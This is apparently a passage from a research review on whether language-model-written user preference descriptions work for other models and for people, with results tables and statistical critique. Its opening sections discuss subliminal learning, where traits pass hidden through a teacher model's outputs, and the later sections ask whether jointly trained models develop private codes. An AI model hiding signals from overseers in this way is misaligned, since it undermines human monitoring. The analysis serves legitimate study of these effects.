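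Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the base matters because the link between owls and particular numbers is an accident of the network's weights. A student with the same weights has the same accidental links, so learning the numbers also moves it towards owls, while a different network has different links. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful connections but create more accidental ones. The preference transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. This supports the argument, but it doesn't prove that accidental links explain all of the transfer in the original models.

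The experiment by Gisler and colleagues is closer to the present question because it used prose, as preference descriptions do, rather than numbers. They gave a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, a prompt about loving an animal and had it paraphrase ordinary sentences faithfully. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt. Preference for wolves and elephants rose by less than three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

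The preference passed to the student even when the sentences contradicted it. Paraphrases of claims such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures" raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 points when the teacher had the dolphin prompt. So the wording of accurate, fluent English can contain a signal separate from its meaning, which a model with the same base as the teacher can pick up. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the basic paraphrase effect in a Llama model with a preference for tigers. What the students learn is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with a teacher prompted to love owls can't show whether the student comes to like owls or just tends to bring them up.

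The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights rather than a small set of added ones. Changing the system prompt often removed most of it. In one test, a Qwen student named wolves 50 per cent of the time under the system prompt from its training, but only 13 per cent with no system prompt, against a baseline of 9 per cent. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe saw a very strong one.

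Some biases do transfer between unrelated models, but these seem to depend more on ordinary meaning. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) examined sets of answers to open-ended questions. These sets can pass a bias between families such as Gemma and GPT, even after filters have removed every explicit mention of the subject. Jürß and Liò averaged each set's embeddings and subtracted those of unbiased answers. A term related to the hidden subject was among the 20 candidates closest to the result in 97 per cent of cases when the unbiased answers came from the same model, and in 57 per cent when they came from other models. The closest words for the same bias also differed between models. For a bias towards the United Kingdom, they included "telly" and "bloke" for GPT-4.1's answers, and "antiques" and "vintage" for Gemma's.

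### Training on text and reading it

In all of these transfer experiments, training on thousands of examples changed the student's weights. A reader of a preference description usually has fixed weights and sees one short text about each person, so hidden signals might be much weaker or absent.

The few tests of reading suggest that a model can't pick up from reading the data what a student learns by training on it. Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud and colleagues also put the teacher's data into a model's prompt and asked other models to judge it, and neither method revealed the hidden trait. The signal that Jürß and Liò found is in the dataset as a whole, not in any single answer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested students that had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network through subliminal training. Their average error was 3.73. Without that training, the same model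 had an average error of 5.59 when given 128 examples in its prompt, worse than giving the same average answer every time (5.46).

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) looked for accidental associations in models with fixed weights. One prompt said the model loves a certain animal, and another said it loves a certain number. If "owl" and a number are linked in both directions, each should make the other more likely. Across 18 animals, the average correlation between the two directions was 0.11 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.08 in a 70-billion-parameter one. In two small Qwen models, it was slightly negative for three-digit numbers. Velmurugan cautions that this doesn't identify how traits pass to a student in training. For a reader of descriptions, the results suggest that such links can exist but are weak, at least for numbers, and vary between model families.

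Fitted readers are an intermediate case, since they train on a writer's descriptions. The subliminal learning result doesn't carry over to them directly, because subliminal students learn to reproduce the teacher's text, while a fitted reader learns to predict people's answers from the text. A fitted reader is more likely to learn from visible differences in vocabulary, such as "telly" versus "antiques". If it trained on GPT-4.1's descriptions of people who like British things, it might get much less from Gemma's descriptions of the same people.

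A model from the same family as the one that wrote a description can have an advantage over other readers, but the experiments on subliminal learning don't show that a hidden code explains it. A simpler explanation is that the two models understand words like "quirky" in the same way.

### Descriptions that need outside knowledge

A description can also fail with a new reader because it assumes knowledge the reader doesn't have. With a limit of 64 tokens, LangPTune's writer described the *Life of Pi* customer as liking action-adventure, science fiction and suspenseful horror, which almost any reader could use. The 128-token version replaced the genres with titles and the remarks about Blu-rays. A reader would have to know that most of *10 Cloverfield Lane* takes place in a cellar to learn from this version that the customer likes tense, enclosed settings.

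On average, the recommender did better with the longer descriptions, perhaps because of the film titles or just because they contain more text. Either way, the recommender's score can't show whether a person who has never seen these films could use the descriptions.

The same can happen with values. "One-nation Conservative" might be an excellent summary of someone's answers to British political questions, but a reader unfamiliar with British politics would get little from it. Like a film title, the phrase can produce a pattern of results similar to that of a model-specific cue, with large gains for some readers and none for others, even though it isn't one. Adding a short explanation should fix the problem if the reader lacks background knowledge, but would probably not help if the original reader was responding to an arbitrary code.

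### Readers that respond to style

A reader might also react to how a description sounds. The best evidence comes from a related task in which models chose between products. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) took 109 products from a shopping site and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write a new description of each from a list of its features. Other models then had to recommend one of two offers, one with the human-written description and one with the machine-written description. Both offers were for the same product, so the choice should have been close to even.

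Seven of the eight models recommended the product with GPT-4's description between 79 and 96 per cent of the time. The eighth, a small Qwen model, did so just over half the time. Human research assistants, who didn't know which text was which, preferred GPT-4's version only 28 per cent of the time. The same test with abstracts of scientific papers was inconclusive, because the research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, 60 per cent of the time.

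These results warrant caution because the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the assistants were a small group, not real customers. GPT-4 also picked the first product about three-quarters of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders so that this bias wouldn't favour either kind of text, but it can still hide how strong the preference for style is.

The models in this study chose products rather than predicting a person's choices. If a reader of preference descriptions favours films with machine-written blurbs, that bias will mostly cancel out, because it affects predictions both with and without the description. A reader that gives more weight to a description of a person when it sounds like a language model wrote it is harder to correct for. Such a reader might gain more from a machine-written description than from a human's paraphrase with the same content. The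 study did not test this.

Mixtral, a model from another company, Mistral, was more biased towards GPT-4's product descriptions than GPT-4 itself was. A description could therefore work for models from several companies because of its style and still do little for a human. Testing it only on other models would not reveal the problem.

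## What happens when a different model reads the description

The most direct way to test whether a description transfers between readers is to give it, unchanged, to another model. Several recent projects trained or prompted a model to write descriptions and claimed that other models could use them. Some then had other models predict people's choices. Others had the models write replies for each person and used a separate model to judge the replies.

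### How AlignXplore+ learns to write

Liu and colleagues ran one of the larger tests, using AlignXplore+, a model they built from Qwen3-8B to write preference descriptions. They trained it in two stages, and in both, a description counted as good if a model could predict the person's choices from it.

In the first stage, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, writes example descriptions for AlignXplore+ to imitate. It is given part of a person's history and the two options in a later choice, but not the person's answer, and describes the preferences that seem relevant. It then predicts the choice from the description alone, and the description is discarded if the prediction is wrong. If at least three descriptions of the person remain, Qwen3-32B merges them. The merged description is added to the training set only if it yields correct predictions for at least 80 per cent of the choices used to check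 it. This produced about 540,000 examples from Amazon book reviews, news clicks and forum discussions.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. AlignXplore+ writes several descriptions of the same person. A reader model uses each one to estimate the probability of a choice the person actually made, and that probability is the reward. A description of the early part of a person's history is also rewarded if the version updated with newer choices predicts well. In the method section, Liu and colleagues describe the reader only as "a powerful downstream model". They later mention testing readers other than the one used for training, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the training reader was Qwen3-8B, their default.

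The researchers gave the finished descriptions to three untrained readers: Qwen3-8B, the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Since Qwen3-32B had filtered the training examples, only GPT-OSS-20B is a test of whether the descriptions work outside the Qwen family.

### A grid of writers and readers

The differences are largest on AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions. The reader sees a post and two replies and has to pick the reply the person preferred. In a thread for general news, one person who follows American politics preferred a comment about a court case on citizenship in American Samoa to a long plea for gun control.

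Four other models also wrote descriptions: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B without the extra training, the very large DeepSeek-R1, and AlignXplore, an earlier description-writing model from some of the same researchers. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reader predicted correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Writer | Qwen3-8B reads | Qwen2.5-7B reads | GPT-OSS-20B reads | Writer's average |
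|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.6 | 55.9 | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 60.5 | 52.2 | 58.5 |
| AlignXplore | 66.6 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| AlignXplore+ | 75.0 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Reader's average | 65.2 | 63.9 | 60.6 | 63.2 |

The writers' averages differ by 20 points and the readers' by less than 5. These differences are main effects. A writer's main effect is how far its average lies above or below the overall average of 63.2, so it is +9.7 for AlignXplore+ and −10.3 for GPT-OSS-20B. If writers and readers had only main effects, one could work out every score from the averages:

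$$\hat{A}_{wr} = \bar{A}_w + \bar{A}_r - \bar{A}$$

The estimated score is $\bar{A}_w + \bar{A}_r - \bar{A}$, where $\bar{A}_w$ is the writer's average, $\bar{A}_r$ is the reader's and $\bar{A}$ is the overall average. An interaction is the real score minus this estimate. For DeepSeek-R1's descriptions and GPT-OSS-20B as the reader, the estimate is 66.2 + 60.6 − 63.2 = 63.6. The real score is 68.6, so the interaction is +5 points, the largest in the grid. The choice of writer accounts for 84 per cent of the variation among the fifteen scores (measured by squared distance from the overall average), the choice of reader for 7 per cent and interactions for 9 per cent.

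In this grid, a writer that does well with one reader mostly does well with the others. If descriptions depended on model-specific cues, we would expect large writer-by-reader interactions, because the same text would be good for one reader and poor for another.

GPT-OSS-20B predicted 47.4 per cent of the choices with its own descriptions, 21 points lower than with DeepSeek-R1's. The two Qwen readers also did badly with GPT-OSS-20B's descriptions, and the averages alone give an estimate of 50.3, so the interaction is only about −3. The low score is therefore little evidence that the model has particular trouble understanding its own writing. GPT-OSS-20B predicted 68.5 per cent of the choices from the raw histories, so it could use the information in them but lost most of it when writing the descriptions. A similar gap appeared when each model wrote its descriptions in two steps, updating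 the first version with later choices. GPT-OSS-20B then scored 51.5 with its own and 68.8 with DeepSeek-R1's.

Simple mistakes by a writer can produce a main effect of the writer, because they would mislead any reader that took them seriously. For example, Qwen3-8B described gun control as a core issue for the person who follows politics, although that person had rejected the post about it.

The remaining interactions are harder to explain. Qwen3-8B's descriptions did a little better than estimated from the averages with both Qwen readers, and 3.6 points worse with GPT-OSS-20B. A shared Qwen vocabulary could explain this, but AlignXplore+ also comes from Qwen, and its score with GPT-OSS-20B is within half a point of the estimate. GPT-OSS-20B may instead be more sensitive to bad descriptions, since its scores vary more between writers than those of either Qwen reader. Liu and colleagues give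 no margins of error for these scores, so interactions of two or three points could also be noise.

### Comparing writers without a baseline

The grid doesn't show how much any reader gained from a description, because the full results don't include scores from the question alone. They do include each reader's score from the raw history.

The gap between a model's score with a description and its score with the raw history depends as much on how well the model copes with a long history as on the value of the description. On AlignX, AlignXplore+'s descriptions beat the raw history by 15 points for Qwen3-8B, 21 for Qwen2.5-7B and only 1 for GPT-OSS-20B. On the film choices in MovieLens, all three models did better with the raw history, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.3 per cent with it against 74.0 with the descriptions.

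The missing baseline matters less when one compares two writers with the same reader. Each gain subtracts the same baseline, so it cancels:

$$G_r(\text{writer 1}) - G_r(\text{writer 2}) = A_r(\text{writer 1}) - A_r(\text{writer 2})$$

where $G_r$ is the reader's gain and $A_r$ is its accuracy. The most useful pair is AlignXplore+ and Qwen3-8B, because AlignXplore+ is Qwen3-8B after training. The difference between them is what the training added, in percentage points:

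| Choices | Qwen3-8B reads | Qwen2.5-7B reads | GPT-OSS-20B reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX forum replies | 12.3 | 13.4 | 17.7 |
| MIND news | 5.3 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| PersonaMem chatbot replies | 3.7 | −0.3 | 5.2 |
| P-Soups replies, informativeness | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Amazon books | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| MovieLens films | 0.7 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| P-Soups replies, expertise | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| P-Soups replies, style | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.5 |

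Where training helped the default reader by more than five points, it helped the other two by about as much or more. If AlignXplore+ had mainly learned to exploit quirks of Qwen models, the gains in the last column should be much smaller than those in the first, but they are larger in six of the eight rows. This is good evidence that the benefit of training transfers, at least to GPT-OSS-20B. The small differences are less reliable. For films with Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, Liu and colleagues report 73.2 per cent for the untrained writer in one table and 74.2 in another, a large enough discrepancy to change whether training appears to help or hurt.

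The added information may still not be about the individual. A writer trained on thousands of people's choices can learn what most people click on and put some of that into every description. Any reader could use such a description, so it would pass a test of transfer across readers, but it would contain little information specific to the person it describes.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues raises this suspicion. They wanted to know whether a description of someone's forum choices could predict the same person's news choices. No one appeared in both datasets, so they paired 1,000 forum users with the news readers whose histories looked most similar. AlignXplore+'s descriptions of the forum users predicted the paired news readers' choices 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent on the ordinary news test, which used descriptions of the news readers themselves. The paired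 choices may have been easier to predict, or the matching may have worked very well. But the descriptions may also have contained general information about which news people prefer. A no-description baseline on the same choices and a test with descriptions of randomly chosen people would each help to separate these explanations.

In the opposite direction, from news to forum replies, AlignXplore+ scored 51.1 per cent, or about chance. Liu and colleagues say this is because a news click reveals little about a person compared with a choice between two forum replies.

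### Rules that one model learns and another applies

A second kind of experiment uses interviews instead of a record of choices. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system in which a model asks a user up to ten questions and then writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold" or "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". A household assistant uses the rules to settle ambiguous requests. For example, if the user asks for a drink with their sandwich, iced tea, water and hot coffee would all fit the request, but the user wants only one of them.

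Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the small GPT-5-nano each learned rules and then tried the other three models' rules. The requests came from three datasets. AmbiK covers kitchen tasks, Mobile Manipulation covers fetching snacks and drinks, and Housekeep covers choosing where to put household objects, with eight possible places for each.

Unlike the AlignXplore+ study, this one has a no-description baseline, but reports it only as an average over models. Without any information about the user, the models chose correctly 50.3 per cent of the time on AmbiK, 28.0 on Housekeep and 30.8 on Mobile Manipulation. With CLIPR the averages were 83.3, 47.8 and 67.1, so there was a substantial gain that could transfer on all three.

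For each reader, Hyk and Saisubramanian used McNemar's test to compare each borrowed set of rules with the reader's own. The test counts only the requests on which one set led to the right action and the other to a wrong one. Suppose there were 30 such requests, and the reader's own rules succeeded on 20 and the borrowed ones on 10. If the two sets were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 10 per cent of the time, so the difference wouldn't be significant. Hyk and Saisubramanian also applied Holm's correction within each dataset, because running many tests makes false alarms likely. With four readers and three borrowed sets each, there are twelve comparisons per dataset, and the strongest needs a p-value of about 0.004 or lower, instead of 0.05, to be significant.

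They found that many of the rules worked across models, and that some readers did better with borrowed rules than with their own. They take this as a sign that the rules capture the user's preferences and don't merely suit the model that wrote them. In their introduction they claim "minimal loss in accuracy", but in their results section they report more cautiously that success varied between datasets and pairs of models. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that two sets of rules are equally good, especially under such a strict threshold.

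A model may score higher with another model's rules than with its own because the other model was a better interviewer. Each model conducted its own interview, and one that learned more about the user would write better rules for every model. This would be a main effect of the writer, as in the AlignX grid. It could be largest in Housekeep, where the models' scores with CLIPR varied most, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Hyk and Saisubramanian suggest that transfer also depends on how similarly two models represent a task, but variation between pairs of models isn't enough to show this.

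The main limitation is that the users weren't real. Each dataset has a single invented profile, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the user under instructions never to add preferences of its own. In Mobile Manipulation, the profile ranks Coke first for any soda request, followed by Pepsi, Sprite and orange soda. In AmbiK, it consists of 57 rules, including a preference for ceramic plates over plastic ones. A profile that is already a list of rules is unusually easy to put in writing. The significance tests also use requests, not people, as the sample, so they can't show whether the results would hold for a second user with different tastes. A separate study with 30 real participants compared CLIPR with other ways of learning preferences but didn't compare readers. Nearly all of them agreed that the rules described them accurately.

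### Predictions by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on real people with a proper baseline. Its method, PLUS, trains a small Qwen writer together with an even smaller Qwen reader. The reader learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, and the writer's reward increases with the probability the reader gives to the preferred reply. As in LangPTune, the two models adapt to each other, so they could develop private conventions.

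Nam and colleagues then gave the descriptions to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which weren't used in the training. The two models had to predict choices from PRISM, the dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with gains in percentage points.

| Conversations | GPT-4o without | GPT-4o with | Gain | GPT-4.1 without | GPT-4.1 with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
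| About values | 65.7 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 3.2 |
| On controversial topics | 52.2 | 73.0 | 20.8 | 69.1 | 72.3 | 3.2 |
| With new people | 65.9 | 72.1 | 6.2 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o clearly gained from the descriptions, so they can't be written entirely in a code that only the small Qwen reader understands. GPT-4.1 gained little or nothing. With about 300 conversations in each row, each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly five points, so GPT-4.1's gains of 3.2 points could be chance.

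The two GPT models reach similar accuracies with the descriptions and differ mainly without them, much like the invented Models A and B. GPT-4.1 may already have most of the information the descriptions provide.

Like AlignXplore+'s descriptions, these may reflect people's preferences in general more than one person's. In the three examples Nam and colleagues print, one person likes clear explanations that acknowledge varying perspectives, another wants detail and an exploration of diverse perspectives, and the third prefers detailed explanations with several credible sources. Most people in PRISM might accept any of these as a description of themselves. On controversial topics, GPT-4o's unaided predictions were barely better than guessing, so any reminder that people tend to prefer balanced, detailed replies might have improved them a lot. Giving GPT-4o someone else's description, as *Textual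 User Taste* did for music, would test this.

The people in the first two rows had contributed other conversations to the training data. For people who had contributed none, the gains were smaller for both readers.

It is also unclear how much the joint training contributed to this transfer. On PRISM, the original reader scored 59.8 per cent when it trained without any information about the person, 61.3 with an untrained writer's descriptions and 62.9 with PLUS. Training the writer added only 1.6 points. It added 9.5 points on a set of simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, where the same small reader scored 69.4 per cent with PLUS and 59.9 with an untrained writer. A larger reader that trained on GPT-4o's descriptions scored 59.3. When the small reader was given a sentence stating which of the two qualities the person valued, it scored 69.1, no better than with PLUS.

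When there are only two kinds of user, a writer can convey everything the reader needs by stating the preference or by consistently using any two phrases, one for each kind. The simulated users would therefore have been the best place to look for a private convention, but Nam and colleagues ran their tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on PRISM, where joint training had made little difference.

### Win rates for generated replies

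PLUS is better known for another result, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each wrote two replies to a new prompt, one with the person's description and one without it. A judge decided which reply the person would prefer, and the person never saw either. The reply written with the description won 72 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 69 per cent for GPT-4.1, but these win rates don't measure how well the models predict a person's choices.

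The judge was a reward model trained on PRISM and given each person's survey ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality. Nam and colleagues tested a reward model with this information on people's actual choices, and it predicted 62.6 per cent of them correctly. A judge with such limited accuracy can still detect a real improvement over hundreds of comparisons. But it can also have a consistent bias, for instance towards longer or more balanced replies, which the descriptions often ask for.

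GPT-4.1 had a win rate of 69 per cent on people who were new to the writer, but the descriptions didn't improve its predictions for new people at all. Perhaps it can predict which of two existing replies someone prefers without the description, but needs the description to write such a reply itself. Or the judge may have favoured something about the replies that the people wouldn't have cared about. In either case, a high win rate is weak evidence that the description helped the reader predict the person's preferences.

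Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, tested more readers but relied on win rates for all the new ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama writer against a copy of the same model that stayed fixed. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, the description $z$ earns the reward

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, z)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x, z)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

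where $\pi$ gives the fixed reader's probability of writing a reply, $\sigma$ is the function that converts any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The description does well if it raises the probability of the preferred reply by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. Both ratios compare the reader with itself, with and without the description, so a no-description baseline is part of the reward. A penalty also keeps the writer close to the original model throughout training, whereas LangPTune's main penalty only compares each version with the previous one.

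Chen and colleagues then gave the descriptions to eight other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o judged whether each model's reply suited the person better with the description or without it, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no difference. The people were artificial, and only the judge could see their personas. In ELIX they differ in education level and want scientific explanations suited to that level. In Review they differ in the tone and length they want from reviews of films and music. Roleplay has more than 1,500 detailed personas.

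| Dataset | Original reader, trained writer | Eight other readers, trained writer | Eight other readers, untrained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX | 63.8 | 70.8 | 55.8 |
| Review | 81.0 | 79.9 | 54.3 |
| Roleplay | 55.4 | 52.6 | 47.6 |

On ELIX and Review, the descriptions helped all eight new readers write more suitable replies. Results on Roleplay were mixed, with win rates from 38 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 63 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. But the original reader hardly benefited on Roleplay either, so the new readers' poor results there don't suggest that the descriptions were specific to the original reader.

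Chen and colleagues report accuracy in predicting people's choices only for the reader model used in training. That model's accuracy rose from 55.6 to 71.5 per cent on ELIX when trained descriptions replaced untrained ones, and from 51.9 to 91.8 per cent on Review. It is not known whether the trained descriptions would also have improved the other eight models' predictions, and GPT-4.1's results with PLUS are a reason not to assume they would.

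### Which writers, tasks and readers do well

A writer's training often matters more than its size. On ELIX, the eight readers had an average win rate of 64.0 per cent with descriptions from an untrained 90-billion-parameter Llama. That was almost seven points lower than with descriptions from the trained writer, which was thirty times smaller. AlignXplore+ also beat the far larger DeepSeek-R1 with every reader on AlignX. But DeepSeek-R1's descriptions of film tastes worked better for both Qwen readers, by 7 points for Qwen3-8B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. AlignXplore+ had trained on books, news and forum replies, but not films.

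Training can nevertheless help with new kinds of choices. In *RLPF*, Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained a small Gemini model to write descriptions, with a reward that depended on whether a fixed Gemini 1.0 Pro could use them to pick a person's next purchase, film or place from four options. Training the small model only on books raised the accuracy of predictions about CDs from 39.7 to 57.3 per cent. Across new tasks and datasets, training improved 16 of 19 results, but predictions of film-watchers' ages got worse.

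Wu and colleagues say that any language model could use such descriptions without retraining, but Gemini 1.0 Pro read the descriptions both in training and in these tests. Success on new tasks makes it unlikely that the writer had learned a trick that only works for guessing the next book, but it may still have learned wording that suits Gemini 1.0 Pro on every task.

POPI's best results came from tasks where people differ in a few broad ways. One sentence can convey an education level or a taste for short, positive reviews, and almost any model will understand it. A detailed persona is harder to infer from the eight examples POPI's writer received, and harder to fit into a paragraph. Housekeep is similarly difficult because a short list of rules can't cover where someone keeps every object in the house.

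A reader model doesn't reliably benefit from being in the same family as the writer. If POPI's Llama writer had learned cues specific to Llama models, the three other Llama readers should have benefited most. On ELIX their win rates were between 60 and 64 per cent, while both Mistral models exceeded 81 per cent. On Review the Llama models were in the middle of the range. Comparing win rates across models is risky because each model's replies are judged against its own unaided replies, but there is no sign of a family advantage. Models from different companies may still share associations, since they learn from much of the same text.

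Description length seems to matter a lot for small reader models. On ELIX, the untrained writer's descriptions averaged 536 tokens and the trained writer's averaged 52. A Llama model with one billion parameters had a win rate of 19 per cent with the long descriptions, far worse than with no description, and 63 per cent with the short ones. Some of the gain from POPI's training for such readers may therefore come from shorter descriptions rather than better descriptions of the person.

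Stronger models handle long inputs much better. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.5 per cent with the untrained writer's long descriptions and 70.9 per cent with the trained writer's short ones. It scored 79.4 per cent when it read the person's four original choices instead of a description, which took up more than 3,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet also had a slightly higher win rate with the original choices on ELIX, but both models did better with the trained writer's descriptions on Review.

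## What happens when a human reads the description

Joint training could have produced text that only the recommender understood, so Gao and colleagues also gave LangPTune's descriptions to people. In their 2024 study, they compared these people with a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The study is still the main evidence on human readers, because very few experiments have asked people to predict a stranger's choices from a model-written description.

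### The LangPTune test

In each of 450 cases, the reader got the catalogue entries for two films and a text about an Amazon customer. The customer had watched one of the films next, and the other was a random film from the test set. The text was either the customer's raw history (four films or series with ratings and reviews), a description by Llama-3-8B before LangPTune's training, or a description by the same model after it. The two films stayed the same whichever text the reader got.

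In one hard case, the customer had enjoyed *Britannia* and *Humanity's End* but felt misled by the science-fiction label on *Arrival*. The description mentioned suspense, good stories, happy endings and a tight budget, and the reader had to choose between *V for Vendetta* and *13 Hours*, a film about soldiers in Benghazi. In an easier case, the customer liked heartwarming stories and Christmas films, and the options were *The Christmas Ornament* and *Arachnophobia*.

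Gao and colleagues recruited 150 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person judged nine customers, three with each kind of text, so only one person read any given text.

| Text | Average length | Average time per question | People correct | GPT-4 correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 465 words | 34.8 seconds | 57.11% | 75.56% | 18.4 points |
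| Untrained description | 292 words | 28.8 seconds | 54.67% | 73.33% | 18.7 points |
| Trained description | 256 words | 29.2 seconds | 58.89% | 76.67% | 17.8 points |

Each human score has a margin of error of four to five points. With the trained descriptions, people picked the right film 265 times, clearly more than the 225 expected by chance. With the untrained descriptions, they picked it 246 times, which is on the edge of what chance could plausibly produce.

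The evidence that trained descriptions help people more than untrained ones is weaker (McNemar's test, p = 0.201). The p-value implies that only one of the two descriptions led to the right film in about 200 cases, roughly 109 for the trained description and 90 for the untrained one. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The true effect of training on human accuracy could plausibly be anything from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of ten. An experiment would need about 2,000 cases, more than four times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of four points. The difference between trained descriptions and raw histories was even smaller (p = 0.624).

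Gao and colleagues also point out that the untrained descriptions often had missing line breaks or stray spaces, which may explain much of their lower score with people. So the test doesn't establish that training made the descriptions easier for people to use, though it gives no sign that training made them harder to use.

### Why GPT-4 did better

GPT-4 seems to have been better at the task than the human readers, whatever text it received. It beat them by about 18 points with all three texts. Its lead was slightly smaller with the trained descriptions than with the raw histories, which suggests that the lead didn't come from a code that LangPTune's writer had learned. The raw histories can't contain such a code, because they consist of catalogue entries and the customers' own reviews, none of it written by a language model. Training the writer also raised the score by about as much for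 people (4.2 points) as for GPT-4 (3.3 points).

Given the margins of error, GPT-4's lead could differ by as much as eight points between two of the texts, so the trained descriptions might still contain a modest signal that only models pick up. The comparison also can't detect a cue that only LangPTune's own recommender responds to.

The untrained writer seems to have left out information that all the readers could have used. People scored 2.4 points lower with its descriptions than with the raw histories, and GPT-4 scored 2.2 points lower, although either difference could be due to chance. Before any training, the recommender's embedding model had a ranking score of 0.037 with the raw histories and 0.023 with the descriptions. This pattern resembles the main effect of the writer in the AlignX grid.

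Some of GPT-4's lead may reflect a difference in effort, since most people must have skimmed the questions. A question with a raw history came to about 570 words, including the two catalogue entries, and people answered it in 35 seconds on average. To read all of it in that time, they would have needed to read nearly 1,000 words a minute, when adults usually read around 240. Even the shorter trained descriptions would have required about 750.

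The pay gave participants little reason to slow down. They received 50 cents plus 65 cents for each correct answer, so random guessing earned an average of 32.5 cents per question, and 59 per cent accuracy earned about 38 cents. Careful reading would have taken a minute and a half per question, for about six cents more than guessing. The three screening questions were very easy (one asked whether a *Star Wars* fan would next watch another *Star Wars* film or *Coco*). GPT-4, by contrast, had to write a one-sentence justification before every answer.

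People who took longer didn't do better. The 108 participants who said they read English "very well" spent between 33 and 42 seconds on a question, depending on the text, and the 39 who said "well" spent about 18. Both groups were right 57 per cent of the time overall. Knowledge of films doesn't explain much either. With the trained descriptions, people who called themselves "extremely familiar" with films scored 58.0 per cent, against 64.6 for the "moderately familiar", although the second group had only 16 people. People may overstate their abilities in self-reports, so it would be better to pay a smaller group to read carefully and see whether the gap to GPT-4 closes.

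### The missing baseline

Everyone in this experiment had a text to base predictions on. Even in the raw-history condition, which Gao and colleagues label "NoProfile", readers had four films' worth of information about the customer. Without a no-text baseline, we don't know how much the descriptions improved either reader's predictions over having no text.

The right baseline may not be 50 per cent, even with two options, because some readers may do better than chance without the description. If GPT-4 knew which film was more popular and the crowd workers didn't, part of its 18-point lead would come from that knowledge rather than from reading. Comparing texts for the same reader is safer, because the reader's baseline cancels out.

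The true baseline can be far from 50 per cent. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 a persona, a profile of facts such as a person's demographics, and asked which of two answers that person had preferred. On the OpinionQA survey questions, it was right 63.4 per cent of the time with the full persona and 58.8 per cent with only the persona's least important fact. On PRISM's chatbot replies, it was right 72.7 per cent of the time in both cases. Nearly all of the persona therefore seems to have added nothing on PRISM, even though the full-persona score was about 23 points above 50 per cent.

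A better version of the LangPTune test would borrow both controls from *Textual User Taste*: no text, and a description of a different person.

### How well people predict other people's tastes

People are not very good at this kind of prediction even when they know the person, so a human score in the high fifties is not as poor as it looks. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, in *Making sense of recommendations* (2019), compared people with a recommender system at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. They chose jokes because humans should have many advantages in judging them. According to *It's No Joke*, a summary of press coverage of the study, they used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The recommender still predicted better than strangers, friends and family did.

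Spouses have years of evidence about their partner's sense of humour, far more than a paragraph could hold, and still guessed less accurately than a system working from data. So if a stranger does only a little better than chance with a preference description, the description may be fine and the stranger may be unable to turn it into a good guess.

An older study, *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*, found that friends consistently gave better recommendations than six early online systems for books and films, including Amazon's. The friends' suggestions mostly reminded people of interests they already knew they had. Those online systems were much cruder than current ones. The task was also different, because a friend can recommend a film they are sure about, while a reader in a prediction test has to judge whichever films come up.

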